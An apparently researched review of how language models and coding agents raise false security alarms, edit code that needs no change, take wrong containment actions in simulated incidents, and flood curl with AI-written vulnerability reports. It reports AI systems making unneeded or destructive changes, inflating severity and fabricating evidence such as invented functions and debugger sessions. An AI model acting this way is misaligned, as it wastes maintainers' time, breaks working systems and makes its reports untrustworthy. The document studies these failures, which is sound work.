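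The percentages probably don't describe current models, because all five models tested are old. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 date from 2024, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Mistral Small 3.1 had appeared by early 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the newest, is a year old. The experiment is easy to repeat, and a team that asks its reviewing tool for a verdict and a fix in one prompt has good reason to test the tool on code it knows is sound.

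### Correct verdicts for the wrong reasons

A model can also flag a vulnerable function but report a fault that isn't there. Most tests count this as a success, even though the person who receives the finding gets a false alarm and isn't warned about the real fault.

*Beyond True or False* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Claude Sonnet 4.5. A function uses `strncpy` to copy a network address and reads past the end of a block of memory. The model classified the function as vulnerable, but its explanation cited a different line and described the faulty use of `strncpy` as good practice. A developer who followed that report would have changed the wrong line and left the vulnerability in place.

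Lu and colleagues measured how often models reach a correct verdict for the wrong reason. They took 114 published vulnerabilities and the corrected version of each, and asked ten models for a verdict and a root cause. GPT-5 then compared each stated cause with the documented one. The reasoning was wrong in 725 of 2,394 correct verdicts (30.3%). GPT-5's judgments are a possible but small source of error. When people checked 400 of them, 9% of its "wrong" labels and 1.5% of its "right" labels were mistaken.

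This understates the problem because the models gave few correct verdicts to begin with. With a plain prompt, they were right in 1,172 of 2,280 cases (51%). Half the functions were vulnerable, so guessing would have given 50%. A stricter measure required a sound answer about both versions of a pair, and every model scored below 30% on it. The ten models included strong reasoning models from 2025, such as Grok 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, and much weaker ones such as GPT-3.5.

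Lu and colleagues sorted the faulty reasoning into twelve types. Misread code and faulty logic were the most common. Models often collected the evidence for a vulnerability and ignored the evidence against it, such as a check elsewhere in the code. A model would make this error if it reported an overflow in `store_name` while the caller's length check was in view. Inventions, such as variables that don't exist, were less common.

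The models also reasoned less accurately when irrelevant details changed. Lu and colleagues rewrote 100 small test programs without changing the vulnerability, for instance by renaming variables and inserting code that never runs. With the plain prompt, the average F1 score for correct reasoning fell from about 53% to 27%. The drop might be smaller on private code, because the original programs come from a public test suite and some models may have seen them in training.

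Lu and colleagues report that training a small model to tie each step of its reasoning to earlier steps or to facts in the code reduced false alarms by about 25% on average.

### Warnings about whole projects

In the tests described so far, researchers chose the code and asked for a verdict on each piece. A tool that searches a whole project instead selects what to report, and it can look up a function's callers before reporting it. Li and colleagues ran their eleven detection methods on 24 active open-source projects or parts of projects and estimated the share of warnings that were false.

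Of the two general coding agents, Codex, running GPT-5.4, reported 44 problems, of which 9 (20%) were false, while Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, reported 131, of which 103 (79%) were false. CodeQL, a conventional analyser, produced warnings that were 86% false in C and C++ projects and 77% false in Java projects. Most of the specialised detectors built on language models were worse still, and one, LLMDFA, produced only false alarms.

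Codex's result needs some caution because Codex also labelled its own warnings as true or false. The researchers checked up to five true and five false labels by hand for each tool and project, enough to cover all 44 of Codex's warnings, but the 94% accuracy they found is for all the tools together. The sample is also small, with two false alarms among 22 warnings in C and C++ and seven among 22 in Java, so the long-run rates could be quite different.

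The gap between the agents is still too large for labelling errors to explain, and Li and colleagues offer a plausible reason. Claude Code tended to report suspicious code before checking whether dangerous data could reach it. It ran 21 commands for every problem it reported, while Codex ran 32. This readiness to report had mixed results on a separate set of known vulnerabilities. Claude Code found 127 of 155 in Java, against 99 for Codex, but in C and C++ it found 65 of 110 and Codex found 66. Each agent ran a different model, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the agent from that of the model.

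Li and colleagues then assigned a main cause to each of 5,896 false alarms, again using Codex and a manual check. In 63% of cases, the tool had misclassified a harmless operation as dangerous. In 15%, it had not followed the code far enough across functions or files. In 9%, it had missed something that made the code safe, such as a guard or a sanitiser (code that removes or rejects dangerous input). These percentages mainly reflect the tools that raised the most false alarms, as one configuration of the detector IRIS produced almost a third of the total. The causes of Claude Code's 103 false alarms were more evenly spread, with 43 due to misclassified operations, 20 to not following the code far enough and 19 to missed safeguards. Of Codex's nine false alarms, three were due to missed safeguards.

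One of Claude Code's errors closely resembles the false alarm about `store_name`. If the Linux kernel function `create_cache` fails after reserving memory, it returns without releasing it. Claude Code reported a memory leak, but the function's caller runs a clean-up routine that releases the memory. Claude Code had access to the whole project, including this routine, but failed to take it into account.

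In another false alarm, a model combined code that can never run together. The text editor Vim has two functions with the same name, one for Windows and one for the Haiku operating system, and any copy of the program contains only one of them. The model assumed that the first of two consecutive calls to that name went to the Haiku version and the second to the Windows version.

A newer model reduced false alarms in some tools but not in others. When Li and colleagues replaced GPT-4 with GPT-5.4 in IRIS, the tool's average number of warnings per project fell from 232 to 22, and the share of warnings that were false fell from 98% to 79%. For RepoAudit in C and C++, that share was 93% with Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 95% with GPT-5.4.

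### Severity and leading questions

None of these five studies tests whether models exaggerate severity. In four, models give a verdict on a piece of code, in some cases with reasons. Li and colleagues collected warnings of different severity levels but treated them alike. One of the twelve types of faulty reasoning that Lu and colleagues describe comes close, in which a model builds an extremely complex or practically impossible attack from weak clues. But they counted it as an error about the cause of a vulnerability and didn't measure whether models overstate the damage from a real one. The evidence of inflated severity therefore still consists of complaints from maintainers, such as the Linux kernel developers, who see the reports that people choose to send them. A direct test would give models confirmed vulnerabilities and compare their severity ratings with the maintainers' final ones.

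There is a similar gap in the evidence on leading questions. "Find the vulnerability in this function" presupposes that there is one, and models seem likely to report one even if the code is sound. Jin and Chen's result with the request for a fix is consistent with this, but all their prompts asked neutrally whether the program met its requirement. Cichoń and Dmitruk used a single wording and say that they did not measure its effect.

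Lu and colleagues come nearest. Their second prompt named a type of weakness and asked whether the function had it. Correct verdicts rose slightly, from 51% to 54%, and the share of them with wrong reasoning fell from 35% to 26%. But the prompt always named the type that the vulnerable version really had. That is a useful hint, whereas a leading question may point to something that isn't there. The missing experiment would name a wrong type, or insist that a flaw exists, and count how often models agree about sound code. (Whether a model accepts such a claim when it comes from another tool is a related problem.)

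The newest models in these studies are Claude Opus 4.8, Grok 4.3, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Their makers have since released stronger models, whose rates may be lower.

### What an isolated function can't show

*Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* includes the caveat that judging one function alone "may be asking an impossible question". This may limit how much the results on pairs can be attributed to weaknesses in the models. If a function's safety depends on its callers, a careful person who saw only the function might also flag both versions. Cichoń and Dmitruk did not measure how well people do on these pairs.

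Missing context can't be the whole explanation, though. Lu and colleagues supplied the functions that each function calls, its callers up to three levels away, and the relevant data types and global variables, but their models still did poorly. Claude Code also raised most of its false alarms when it had access to the entire project. I think many of these judgments require context and models often fail to use it, but the studies differ too much in their models and code to tell how much each of these two problems contributes.

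A function labelled "corrected" is free of one known vulnerability but may still contain another. If a model finds the second one, a paired test normally records a false alarm even though the model is right. Lu and colleagues allowed for this when they examined 400 answers by hand, and found 14 that flagged a corrected version for reasons they accepted.

Whole-project tests avoid some of these problems, but nobody knows how many vulnerabilities the 24 projects contain, so the share of false warnings doesn't show how many a tool missed. An agent could reach a low share by reporting only the most obvious vulnerabilities.

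Some vulnerabilities depend on how functions interact. The code of `store_name` is the same whether its caller limits names to 50 bytes or, by mistake, to 500. A model given only `store_name` has to give the same answer in both cases, so it will be wrong in one of them.

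## Tests of whether models change code that needs no change

Suppose someone reports that overlong names crash the invented service. A developer corrects the mistyped limit but forgets to close the report, and a coding agent later picks it up. The agent should confirm that the service now rejects overlong names, and then leave the code alone.

### Bug reports that are out of date

*Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) introduces FixedBench, a test built from 200 real bug reports and requests ("issues"). They were chosen at random from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used collection of issues from open-source Python projects. Each issue comes with the developers' fix and with tests that fail before the fix and pass after it. An agent normally receives the issue and the faulty code, but here the researchers applied the fix first and then presented the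 issue as if it were still open. Any change to executable code counted as a failure, though the agent could add tests, comments or documentation.

The project's history showed the fix as the most recent change, and the tests were ready to run, but the five models still made unneeded changes in 35 to 65% of cases. Claude Sonnet 4.6 left the code alone in 65% of cases and GPT-5.4 mini in 60.5%. When the researchers removed the history and made the agents install the necessary software themselves, those figures fell to 50% and 52.5%. In another version, they added a test for the reported bug, and the test would have passed at once, but the figures rose only to 72.7% and 70%. Letting GPT-5.4 mini reason for longer made no significant difference.

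GPT-5.4 labelled Sonnet's actions in each run. Among the runs with unneeded changes, 87% included a fix for a problem other than the reported one, and 47% included an edit that had no effect on what the program does. The second figure is probably too high, because GPT-5.4 used that label more often than people did when they labelled 50 runs. Some of the fixes for unreported problems may have been improvements. FixedBench counts helpful, harmful and pointless changes alike, so it measures how often agents changed code, not how often they did damage.

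### Permission to do nothing

Gloaguen and colleagues compared four prompts. The table shows how often two of the models correctly left the fixed code alone.

| Prompt | What it adds to the issue | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue | Nothing | 65.0% | 60.5% |
| Edit | Edit the code to address the issue | 56.5% | 36.5% |
| Reproduce | Reproduce the issue, then fix it | 65.5% | 47.5% |
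| Abstain or fix | Reproduce the issue; if it is absent, report that and change nothing; otherwise fix it | 80.5% | 88.5% |

The "reproduce" prompt made no difference to Sonnet and made GPT-5.4 mini worse, even though an agent that can't reproduce a bug should suspect that the bug has gone. The labelled runs help to explain this for Sonnet. With "reproduce", Sonnet acknowledged in 159 of 200 runs that the bug was already fixed but left the code alone in only 131, so in at least 28 runs it acknowledged the fix and changed the code anyway. With "abstain or fix", it acknowledged the fix in 162 runs and left the code alone in 161. Sonnet had much the same information in both cases, but "abstain or fix" made reporting the bug's absence an acceptable way to finish.

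After the instruction to reproduce the issue, the "reproduce" prompt continues "Then fix the issue" and includes no instruction for cases where the bug is no longer present. An agent that edits sound code is therefore partly following the prompt. Similarly, the models in Jin and Chen's tests rejected more correct programs when the prompt requested a fix.

None of the prompts noticeably reduced the number of real bugs that the agents fixed. On unfixed SWE-bench issues, Sonnet solved 70–72.5% and GPT-5.4 mini 61–69%, depending on the prompt. On this evidence, a team could adopt "abstain or fix" without fixing fewer real bugs, but the test included only untouched bugs and complete fixes, not partial fixes.

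### Code that is only half fixed

Gloaguen and colleagues also tested the agents on code that still needed a change. They took failed fixes by a weak model, GPT-5 nano, applied them to the code for 150 issues, and gave the agents the original issue reports. With the plain prompt, Sonnet wrongly left the code unchanged in 70.7% of cases and GPT-5.4 mini in 77.3%. The "abstain or fix" prompt raised those error rates to 81.3% and 93.6%.

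Sonnet thus abstained slightly more often when the code was faulty (70.7%) than when it was sound (65.0%). The two figures come from different sets of issues, so they don't establish that Sonnet's decision to edit is useless as a sign that code needs editing. The half-fixed issues are much harder, and GPT-5 nano had failed to solve any of them. Even when it started without a faulty fix, Sonnet solved only 27.3% of them, compared with 72% of the issues in the main test.

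Comparing results within each set is safer. Sonnet solved 72% of the main set in its original state, so it must have edited the code in at least that share of cases. Once the developers' fix was in place, it edited the code in 35%. Sonnet can therefore often distinguish an untouched bug from a repaired one. On the harder set, the faulty fix lowered its success rate from 27.3% to 8.7%. One possible reason is that a partial fix can correct the example in the bug report but leave related inputs broken, so an agent that reruns only the example would find no error. A security team would face the same problem with a patch that blocks the published demonstration of an attack but not a variation on it.

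### Action bias or poor discrimination

Gloaguen and colleagues attribute the unneeded edits to action bias, a general preference for acting. This fits poorly with the results on half-fixed code, where the agents mostly did too little. An inability to tell sound code from faulty code could explain the errors on both sets, but not the runs in which Sonnet acknowledged that the bug was gone and edited the code anyway.

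Models seem both to miss that a bug is already fixed and to edit the code despite noticing, in proportions that depend on the prompt. With the plain prompt, Sonnet made unneeded changes in 70 runs, and GPT-5.4 found an acknowledgement that the bug was fixed in about 18 of them. Most of the unneeded edits therefore look like failures to notice, although the true number of acknowledgements may be higher because GPT-5.4 missed a quarter of the behaviours that people identified. Sonnet tried to reproduce the bug first in 30% of the runs that ended in unneeded edits, compared with 49% of the runs where it correctly left the code alone.

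The "abstain or fix" prompt mainly made the agents more reluctant to act. It reduced Sonnet's edits by 15.5 percentage points on fixed code, which needed no edit, and by 10.6 points on half-fixed code, which still needed one. For GPT-5.4 mini, the reductions were 28 and 16 points. The larger effect on fixed code may also reflect better judgement, but this is hard to establish because the two sets differ.

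A paired test can separate the two problems better. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has 263 pairs of everyday computer tasks, such as booking travel and managing files. The agent should act in one version of each task and abstain in the other, and the versions differ in a single detail. In one pair, the version that calls for abstention has a file dated 2024 that an official register lists as 2025. As with pairs of functions, an agent that decides at random would get at most 25% of pairs right on average. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% right, so it could evidently tell the versions apart, though far from reliably. Thirteen models scored below 50%.

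Some agents in these tests abstained too late. One cancelled a flight, found no suitable replacement and only then reported that it could not complete the task. A security agent would make the same kind of mistake if it disconnected a server before reading the maintenance schedule.

### Possible causes

Gloaguen and colleagues suspect that training causes the bias towards action. Developers reward coding models for completing tasks, and most of those tasks require a change, so a model seldom earns a reward by leaving code alone. This explanation is plausible but remains a hypothesis, because the researchers did not compare a model trained with tasks that need no change to one trained without them.

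Models may also accept the premise of a request, and the premise of a bug report is that there is a bug. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (Okumura, 2026) found a similar effect in business advice. Four models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT 5.5, received descriptions of a correlation between AI use and an organisation's results, with data too weak to show that one caused the other. The models withheld a causal judgment in 91.7–100% of cases when the prompt called for academic scrutiny, but in only 6.7–18.3% when it called for practical advice. A one-sentence request to reconsider the causal relationship then restored their caution in 71.4–100% of cases.

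The models could evidently recognise weak evidence, but the request for advice affected whether they mentioned it. Okumura suggests that training for helpfulness is responsible, but he too observed only the models' answers. His request to reconsider also hinted strongly at the answer he wanted, so the models may have recovered partly because they were again complying with the request. His explanation and the one from coding tasks could both be right, since training on requests that deserve action would also teach a model to trust their premises.

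### How much successful repairs change

An agent that is right to act can still change too much, as when it rewrites the name-handling code to correct one number. Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026), in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, looked for unneeded changes in 7,660 patches by 18 models. All the patches had passed their tasks' tests. The models worked through GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent from GitHub. Microsoft owns GitHub and employs the researchers.

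The researchers split each patch into blocks of neighbouring changed lines, then undid one block at a time and reran the tests. A block counted as unneeded if the tests still passed without it. Suppose a patch to the invented service corrects the limit and also renames a variable elsewhere. If the correction is undone, a test that uses an overlong name as input fails. If the renaming is undone, the tests still pass.

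On SWE-bench Verified, an average of 11% of the code blocks in an agent's patch were unneeded. This average weights every patch equally, including the many small ones. A patch with only one block always counts as 0% unneeded, because undoing that block brings the bug back. When Goel and colleagues pooled the blocks from nearly all the patches, about a quarter were unneeded (3,753 of 14,591).

The developers' own patches for the same issues had a slightly larger share of unneeded code, an average of 14% per patch and 33% of all blocks. Eleven of the 18 models left less unneeded code than the developers, and three, all versions of Gemini Flash, left more. The median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developers, but much of the difference was in tests, and the ratio outside test files was 1.09. On DeepSWE, a collection of longer programming tasks, about 20% of the agents' code and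 21% of the developers' code was unneeded.

Passing tests is weak evidence that a block is unneeded, because tests rarely cover everything a program should do. Goel and colleagues therefore had a model, GPT-6.1 Sol, write short scripts that ran the code around each supposedly unneeded block. They ran the scripts on the full patch, the patch without the block and the developers' version. The comparison with developers depended on which differences in behaviour the researchers counted as a reason to keep a block.

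| When a block counts as needed | Average unneeded share, agents | Average unneeded share, developers |
|---|---|---|
| The tests fail without it | 11.3% | 13.6% |
| The tests fail without it, or it produces behaviour that the developers' version also has | 7.5% | 3.0% |
| The tests fail without it, or it affects behaviour in any way | 2.2% | 3.0% |

The second definition is the stricter test of agents, and it turns their lead of 2.3 percentage points into a deficit of 4.5. But it favours developers, because a developer's block that affects behaviour will almost always match the developers' own version, while an agent's block has to match a choice that somebody else made. A sensible safeguard that the developers never thought of would count as unneeded. The third definition errs the other way, because it never counts a block as unneeded if it changes behaviour, even when nobody wanted the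 change. The results suggest that agents did about as well as developers on these tasks, but they don't show that either group did better.

Of the unneeded agent blocks that the researchers examined with scripts, 89% affected what the program did, for instance by raising an error on an unusual input, so reviewers can't treat the excess as cosmetic. For 45% of the blocks, the developers' version behaved like the agent's patch with the block removed. Agents added 83% of the unneeded blocks while writing their fixes and only 4% during debugging steps, so most of the excess wasn't leftover debugging code. When Goel and colleagues asked the models to justify each block and drop any they couldn't, the models found only 36% of the unneeded blocks, and about a third of what they dropped was needed.

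These findings are compatible with FixedBench because the two studies measured different things. Gloaguen and colleagues tested whether agents act when no action is needed, while Goel and colleagues measured how much agents changed in successful attempts at tasks that did require a change. A model could write small patches and still write one for every outdated report. Goel and colleagues' later study also includes newer models, such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, which might score better on FixedBench than the five models Gloaguen and colleagues tested.

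Both studies use general software work, not security tasks. Like Jin and Chen's filter, block reversal would need tests that include attacks before anyone could use it on security patches. Without such tests, undoing a new length check in `store_name` would leave every test passing, and the check would count as unneeded even though it fixes the vulnerability.

### Repairs prompted by false security warnings

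*SecReason* (Han, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports a small experiment that is closer to security work. The researchers built a system that checks code against security rules while a model is still drafting it. If a rule matches, the system interrupts the model, inserts a warning into its reasoning and lets it continue. They compared this with the more usual arrangement, in which the model finishes its code, receives the warning and writes a new version.

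To test the effect of false warnings, they chose fifteen programming tasks that two models, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B, had completed securely without help. They then deliberately wrote rules that flagged harmless code. Some rules flagged code that the program could do without, such as one of two equivalent ways to reserve memory. Others flagged code that every correct solution needs, such as a call to a hashing library in a task about hashing. Each warning described a vulnerability and ended with an instruction to fix it while keeping the program working. Each model attempted each task five times, and the table shows how many of the 75 resulting programs didn't work.

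| False warnings | Qwen, warned after finishing | Qwen, warned while drafting | Gemma, warned after finishing | Gemma, warned while drafting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| About replaceable code | 8 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| About indispensable code | 11 | 2 | 8 | 4 |

Warnings that arrived after the code was finished did the most damage when they concerned essential code, as one would expect if the models obeyed them. The researchers read the models' reasoning for five of the tasks. When a warning arrived after the code was finished, the model accepted it as something to satisfy, at least at first, in 75% of 92 cases. When a warning arrived during drafting, the model explicitly rejected it in 45% of 93 runs. In another 38% it accepted the warning but checked the suggested fix against its plan before acting, and in 17% it carried on without addressing it.

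Han and colleagues suggest that a model can compare an early warning with the plan it is still working on, whereas a late one arrives as a new instruction. But the late warnings also made the model regenerate the whole program, which allows more mistakes, so timing may not be the only cause. The counts are small, and both models are much weaker than commercial coding models. The table also understates unneeded changes, because it omits programs that a model rewrote needlessly but that still work.

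### Unneeded containment in security operations

In a SOC, the equivalent of an unneeded patch is cutting off a healthy computer or locking an innocent user's account. *OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) tested four models for this on 40 simulated incidents each. The model acted as an agent that read logs, alerts and emails and had up to 15 steps to investigate, isolate computers, block internet domains or reset accounts. Meanwhile, a simulated attacker moved from a deceptive email to stolen passwords and then towards the company's data.

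| Model | Incidents with any containment | Incidents with at least one wrong containment | Average step of first containment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 82.5% | 4.1 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 92.5% | 65% | 9.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 75% | 57.5% | 8.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.5% | 45% | 10.6 |

All four models identified the real threat whenever they acted, but they also acted against other targets. Only 38–54% of their containment actions came after they had fetched trustworthy evidence about the target. Barnes concludes that the models can detect attacks but lack restraint, and he rates Sonnet's judgement the best of the four.

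The table supports that ranking less than it seems to. Every incident involved a real attack, so Sonnet let the attack continue in the 37.5% of incidents where it took no containment action. Sonnet acted less often, but when it did act, it was about as likely as DeepSeek or Gemini to target something innocent. Among incidents in which the model acted, the share with at least one such wrong action was 72% for Sonnet, 70% for DeepSeek, 77% for Gemini and 82.5% for GPT-5.2.

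The rates may be higher than in ordinary work because the evidence in every incident included text planted to mislead the agent, and the prompt listed every containment tool with examples of its use. No incident was entirely a false alarm, so the simulation can't show whether an agent would leave a healthy network alone.

*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) describes a simulation that includes some harmless activity resembling an attack, such as an engineer's work during an incident. Software isolated a computer or account if a model classified it as malicious with at least 80% confidence. The software took 16 such actions a day, 2 of them against harmless targets. Raising the required confidence to 95% reduced this to 14 actions a day, 1.3 of them against harmless targets. Automatic containment took a median of 8.9 minutes, compared with 28.7 when people reviewed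 every alert. But it contained only 17 of the 73 attacks, while human review contained 32, partly because the model misclassified real attacks as harmless. The missed attacks look like a larger problem here than the actions against harmless targets.

Agents cleaning up after a proven attack also tend to do too little. In *SecRespond* (2026), 23 models examined copies of ten compromised cloud computers and wrote plans to repair them. They usually found the problems that existing alerts pointed to, but often missed intrusions that had raised no alert, and no model produced a complete diagnosis and repair plan for any of the ten. Such plans can also include needless steps. *Incident Response Planning Using a Lightweight Large Language Model with Reduced Hallucination* (2025) defines a "hallucinated" response as one that doesn't affect recovery time. Its method generates several candidate actions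 and picks the one with the shortest predicted recovery time. This relies on the model's own predictions and can't help if every candidate is useless. None of these tests covers security advice to individuals, such as needlessly telling someone to reset a password or wipe a laptop.

Designers may also want a model to overreact at some stages. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) includes a prompt for a model that makes the final decision on an alert. According to the prompt, a missed attack is far worse than an unnecessary escalation, and the model may close an alert only if the evidence supports a harmless explanation for the activity or the alert itself contains nothing suspicious. Finding no other signs of an attack is not enough. Setting the threshold for acting by the relative harm of the two errors is reasonable here because escalation only sends the alert to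 an analyst. The same instruction would be much harder to justify for a model that can disconnect a hospital's server.

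## Records from software projects that receive AI findings

The tests in the last two sections used code and tasks that researchers had selected. Software maintainers have to judge whatever people and companies send them, without knowing in advance which findings are correct. One of the most detailed public records comes from curl, a program and code library for transferring data over the internet, with many billions of installations. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, regularly publishes figures about the vulnerability reports it receives. The project also aims to publish the reports it rejects, so outsiders can see its false alarms as well as its vulnerabilities.

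### Reports to curl from 2019 to 2026

In April 2019, curl started a bug bounty on the HackerOne platform, offering payment for vulnerability reports. It had received 415 reports by January 2024 (Stenberg, 2024, *The I in LLM stands for intelligence*). The maintainers confirmed 64 (15%) as security problems and classed another 77 (19%) as informative, which usually meant ordinary bugs. The remaining 66% were neither. Stenberg didn't consider this a big problem, because bad reports were usually easy to recognise and discard.

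Language models made false reports harder to recognise. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026), slides for a talk, examines one such report. It named a function that does not exist, described a crash that does not happen, and included a made-up session with a debugger, a tool for inspecting a running program. Maintainers call reports like this "slop". They take longer to dismiss than an ordinary mistake because they include made-up evidence for the false claim.

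*Death by a thousand slops* (Stenberg, 2025) reports that by early July 2025, about 20% of that year's submissions were AI slop and only about 5% had turned out to be genuine vulnerabilities. The other reports must have become worse too, because about 12% of all submissions would have been genuine if the non-slop reports had been as good as before. Stenberg suspected that AI had also misled many of the people who sent those reports, but less visibly. He also considered that earlier researchers might already have found the easy vulnerabilities, which would have lowered the base rate for later ones.

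That same year, AI tools helped curl more when their makers worked directly with the maintainers. Two companies, ZeroPath and Aisle, sent lists with a total of 809 possible issues. The maintainers reviewed them all and fixed the roughly 15%, or about 120, that they confirmed as problems, according to Stenberg (2025), in *[Daniel's week] October 17, 2025*, one of his weekly emails. This figure covers problems of every kind, unlike the 15% from the bounty's early years, which covers only vulnerabilities. Stenberg later estimated that AI tools had led to 200 to 300 fixes in eight to ten months, and that probably a dozen or more of the findings were vulnerabilities. That would be about one vulnerability for every 20 fixes.

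Meanwhile, the public channel kept getting worse. In one week of December 2025, the maintainers confirmed none of the twelve submissions they received through HackerOne, although good reports were arriving by other routes, including email (Stenberg (2025), in *[Daniel's week] December 20, 2025*). The project ended the bounty on 31 January 2026, after paying more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities.

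At the same time, curl moved its reporting from HackerOne to GitHub. The number of reports fell, but slop soon appeared there too. In the *Tag Archives* of his blog, Stenberg lists fifteen shortcomings of GitHub's reporting system, including that the project couldn't publish rejected reports and mark them as invalid. After a month, on 1 March, curl returned to HackerOne, still without rewards.

Stenberg (2026), in *High-Quality Chaos*, said in April that slop was no longer a problem for curl. The share of reports confirmed as vulnerabilities had returned to 15–16%, while reports were arriving about twice as often as in 2025. That month curl received one every 20 hours on average, which at a 15% confirmation rate means a new vulnerability every five or six days.

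The confirmation rate was therefore about the same as in the bounty's early years, but the unconfirmed reports were better. Stenberg later said that, on average, about 43% of reports described ordinary bugs for most of 2026, compared with 19% in the January 2024 figures. If the 15–16% confirmation rate also held over that longer period, about 40% of reports described neither a vulnerability nor a bug, down from 66%.

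Slop is now rare but has not disappeared. In August, the maintainers banned a researcher whose AI had, in Stenberg's view, grossly misled him. In the autumn, Stenberg wrote in the security posts of the same *Tag Archives* that the project had received hundreds of reports within a few months, all prepared with some help from AI, and that they were typically accurate. In his October slides, he described AI as great at finding bugs but "still weak at understanding security context".

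### Whether the bounty attracted bad reports

A bounty gives people a reason to send findings that are probably wrong. Suppose a report costs 50 cents to generate and a confirmed vulnerability earns $500. Sending the report is profitable if it has more than one chance in 1,000 of success, because the maintainers, rather than the sender, spend the time checking the reports that fail. Language models made this problem worse by removing almost all the work of writing a plausible report.

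The timing at curl fits this explanation, since the rewards ended in January and Stenberg considered the slop gone by April. But he said on LinkedIn that the main reason was better tools, the Swedish magazine Elektroniktidningen reported. HackerOne had changed almost nothing that could explain the improvement, and many projects that don't use HackerOne saw it too. In a poll he called unscientific, developers from more than 25 projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, confirmed the same trend.

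HackerOne's own comparison shows that curl's volume of reports rose sharply in the year before curl stopped paying bounties, while volumes were flat or fell slightly at other open-source programmes that paid them, such as those of Ruby, Node and Rails. Bounties alone therefore can't have caused the rise at curl. Stenberg still suspects that they were a large part of the cause, and he admits that he doesn't know why curl suffered more than the others.

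In May 2026, when curl's reports were already good, GitHub was struggling with submissions that showed no real security impact, according to Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports*. GitHub had kept its reward programme, but the two organisations differ in too many other ways to tell whether rewards explain the difference. The comparison does suggest that better tools don't remove speculative reports everywhere. Rewards probably attracted some of curl's bad reports, but the evidence doesn't show how many.

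Ending the bounty reduced the workload only briefly. The number of reports fell in February, then rose to twice the 2025 rate even though the project no longer paid for them. A project that stops paying may therefore get fewer invented reports, but the total is unlikely to stay lower.

### Scans by Anthropic and OpenAI's partner

Three scans with ties to AI developers show in more detail what curl's maintainers accept and reject. The first used Mythos, a model that Anthropic initially gave to only a few organisations because it considered the model dangerously good at finding security flaws. Someone with access ran it on curl's roughly 178,000 lines of code, and the project received the report on 6 May 2026.

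The report listed five "confirmed security vulnerabilities". According to its description of the method, several model instances read the files in parallel, and the main session then checked each candidate against the source code again. "Confirmed" therefore meant that the same AI system had both made and checked the findings. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that the curl security team spent several hours on the five findings and concluded that one was a low-severity vulnerability and one was an ordinary bug. The other three were false alarms about shortcomings that curl's documentation already describes.

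Those three resemble the GitHub reports in the first section that were technically accurate but did not account for the software's security guarantees. The same Mythos report described about twenty ordinary bugs, with barely any false alarms. In this small sample, the system was good at noticing odd code behavior but poor at deciding whether it mattered for security.

Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos was mainly marketing, since he saw no evidence that it found more or deeper problems than earlier tools. He acknowledged that this comparison is unfair to Mythos in one respect. The earlier tools searched code that had more bugs, and ones that were easier to find. Maintainers had fixed hundreds of those bugs before Mythos searched the code, so it faced a lower base rate of bugs.

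However, curl probably had many more vulnerabilities than the short list included. Five weeks later, it had 18 confirmed vulnerabilities to announce with its next release, and Mythos had found one of them. Most of the other 17 were probably in the code that Mythos scanned, because projects normally announce a vulnerability only if it affects a released version.

In the second scan, in early June, an engineer from the security company Trail of Bits spent a week on curl as part of a collaboration with OpenAI. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*, presumed that the engineer had used OpenAI's models. The scan produced a list of 22 issues of varying severity. The maintainers confirmed one as a vulnerability and described the others as a mixture of bugs, unclear documentation and a few false alarms. One in 22 is a poor measure of the scan's precision, though, because the list wasn't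 limited to claimed vulnerabilities.

The third record, from curl, is the most informative. Anthropic's OSS Scanner searches important open-source projects for vulnerabilities and sends its findings to the maintainers. curl joined at the end of October 2026, and on 5 November it received an automated email reporting 45 vulnerabilities, one rated medium severity and 44 rated low. Each came with a report and a reproducer, a small program or set of steps that triggers the problem. The email also listed 23 ordinary bugs, which the maintainers had not yet examined when Stenberg described the outcome in *curl on OSS-Scanner*.

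The maintainers judged all 45 claimed vulnerabilities and confirmed five, all of low severity, including the one that Anthropic had rated medium. They considered 36 to be ordinary bugs, three not to be bugs, and one to be completely wrong. The fix suggested for that last finding would have replaced correct code in curl with code that had the vulnerability the finding described.

The table compares what each source sent with what curl's maintainers decided.

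| Source | Sent to curl | Confirmed vulnerabilities | Other real problems | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounty reports, 2019 to January 2024 | 415 reports | 64 | 77, mostly ordinary bugs | 274 |
| ZeroPath and Aisle, 2025 | 809 possible issues | Included in the next column | About 120, all fixed | About 690 |
| Mythos, May 2026 | 5 claimed vulnerabilities | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Trail of Bits with OpenAI, June 2026 | 22 issues | 1 | Most of the other 21 | A few |
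| OSS Scanner, November 2026 | 45 claimed vulnerabilities | 5 | 36 | 4 |

OSS Scanner's precision is 91% if every real problem counts as a correct finding and 11% if only vulnerabilities do. The 11% is below curl's average for reports in 2026, even though four of every five findings described a genuine bug. Stenberg judged the reports to be of high quality but "way too eager" to call bugs vulnerabilities.

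Confirmed findings may also remain unfixed. When Stenberg wrote his post, eleven of the problems still needed a fix. Many of the reports included a proposed patch. A few of these patches were almost exactly right, but more often someone had to work through a long report and write the fix.

### How severity changed on review

The earlier tests of models provided only complaints from maintainers about inflated severity, not direct evidence of it. The 45 OSS Scanner findings come closer to measuring it, because each had a stated severity and people who know the code then rated it again. The maintainers kept the rating of four findings, lowered one from medium to low, raised none and found no vulnerability in the other 40.

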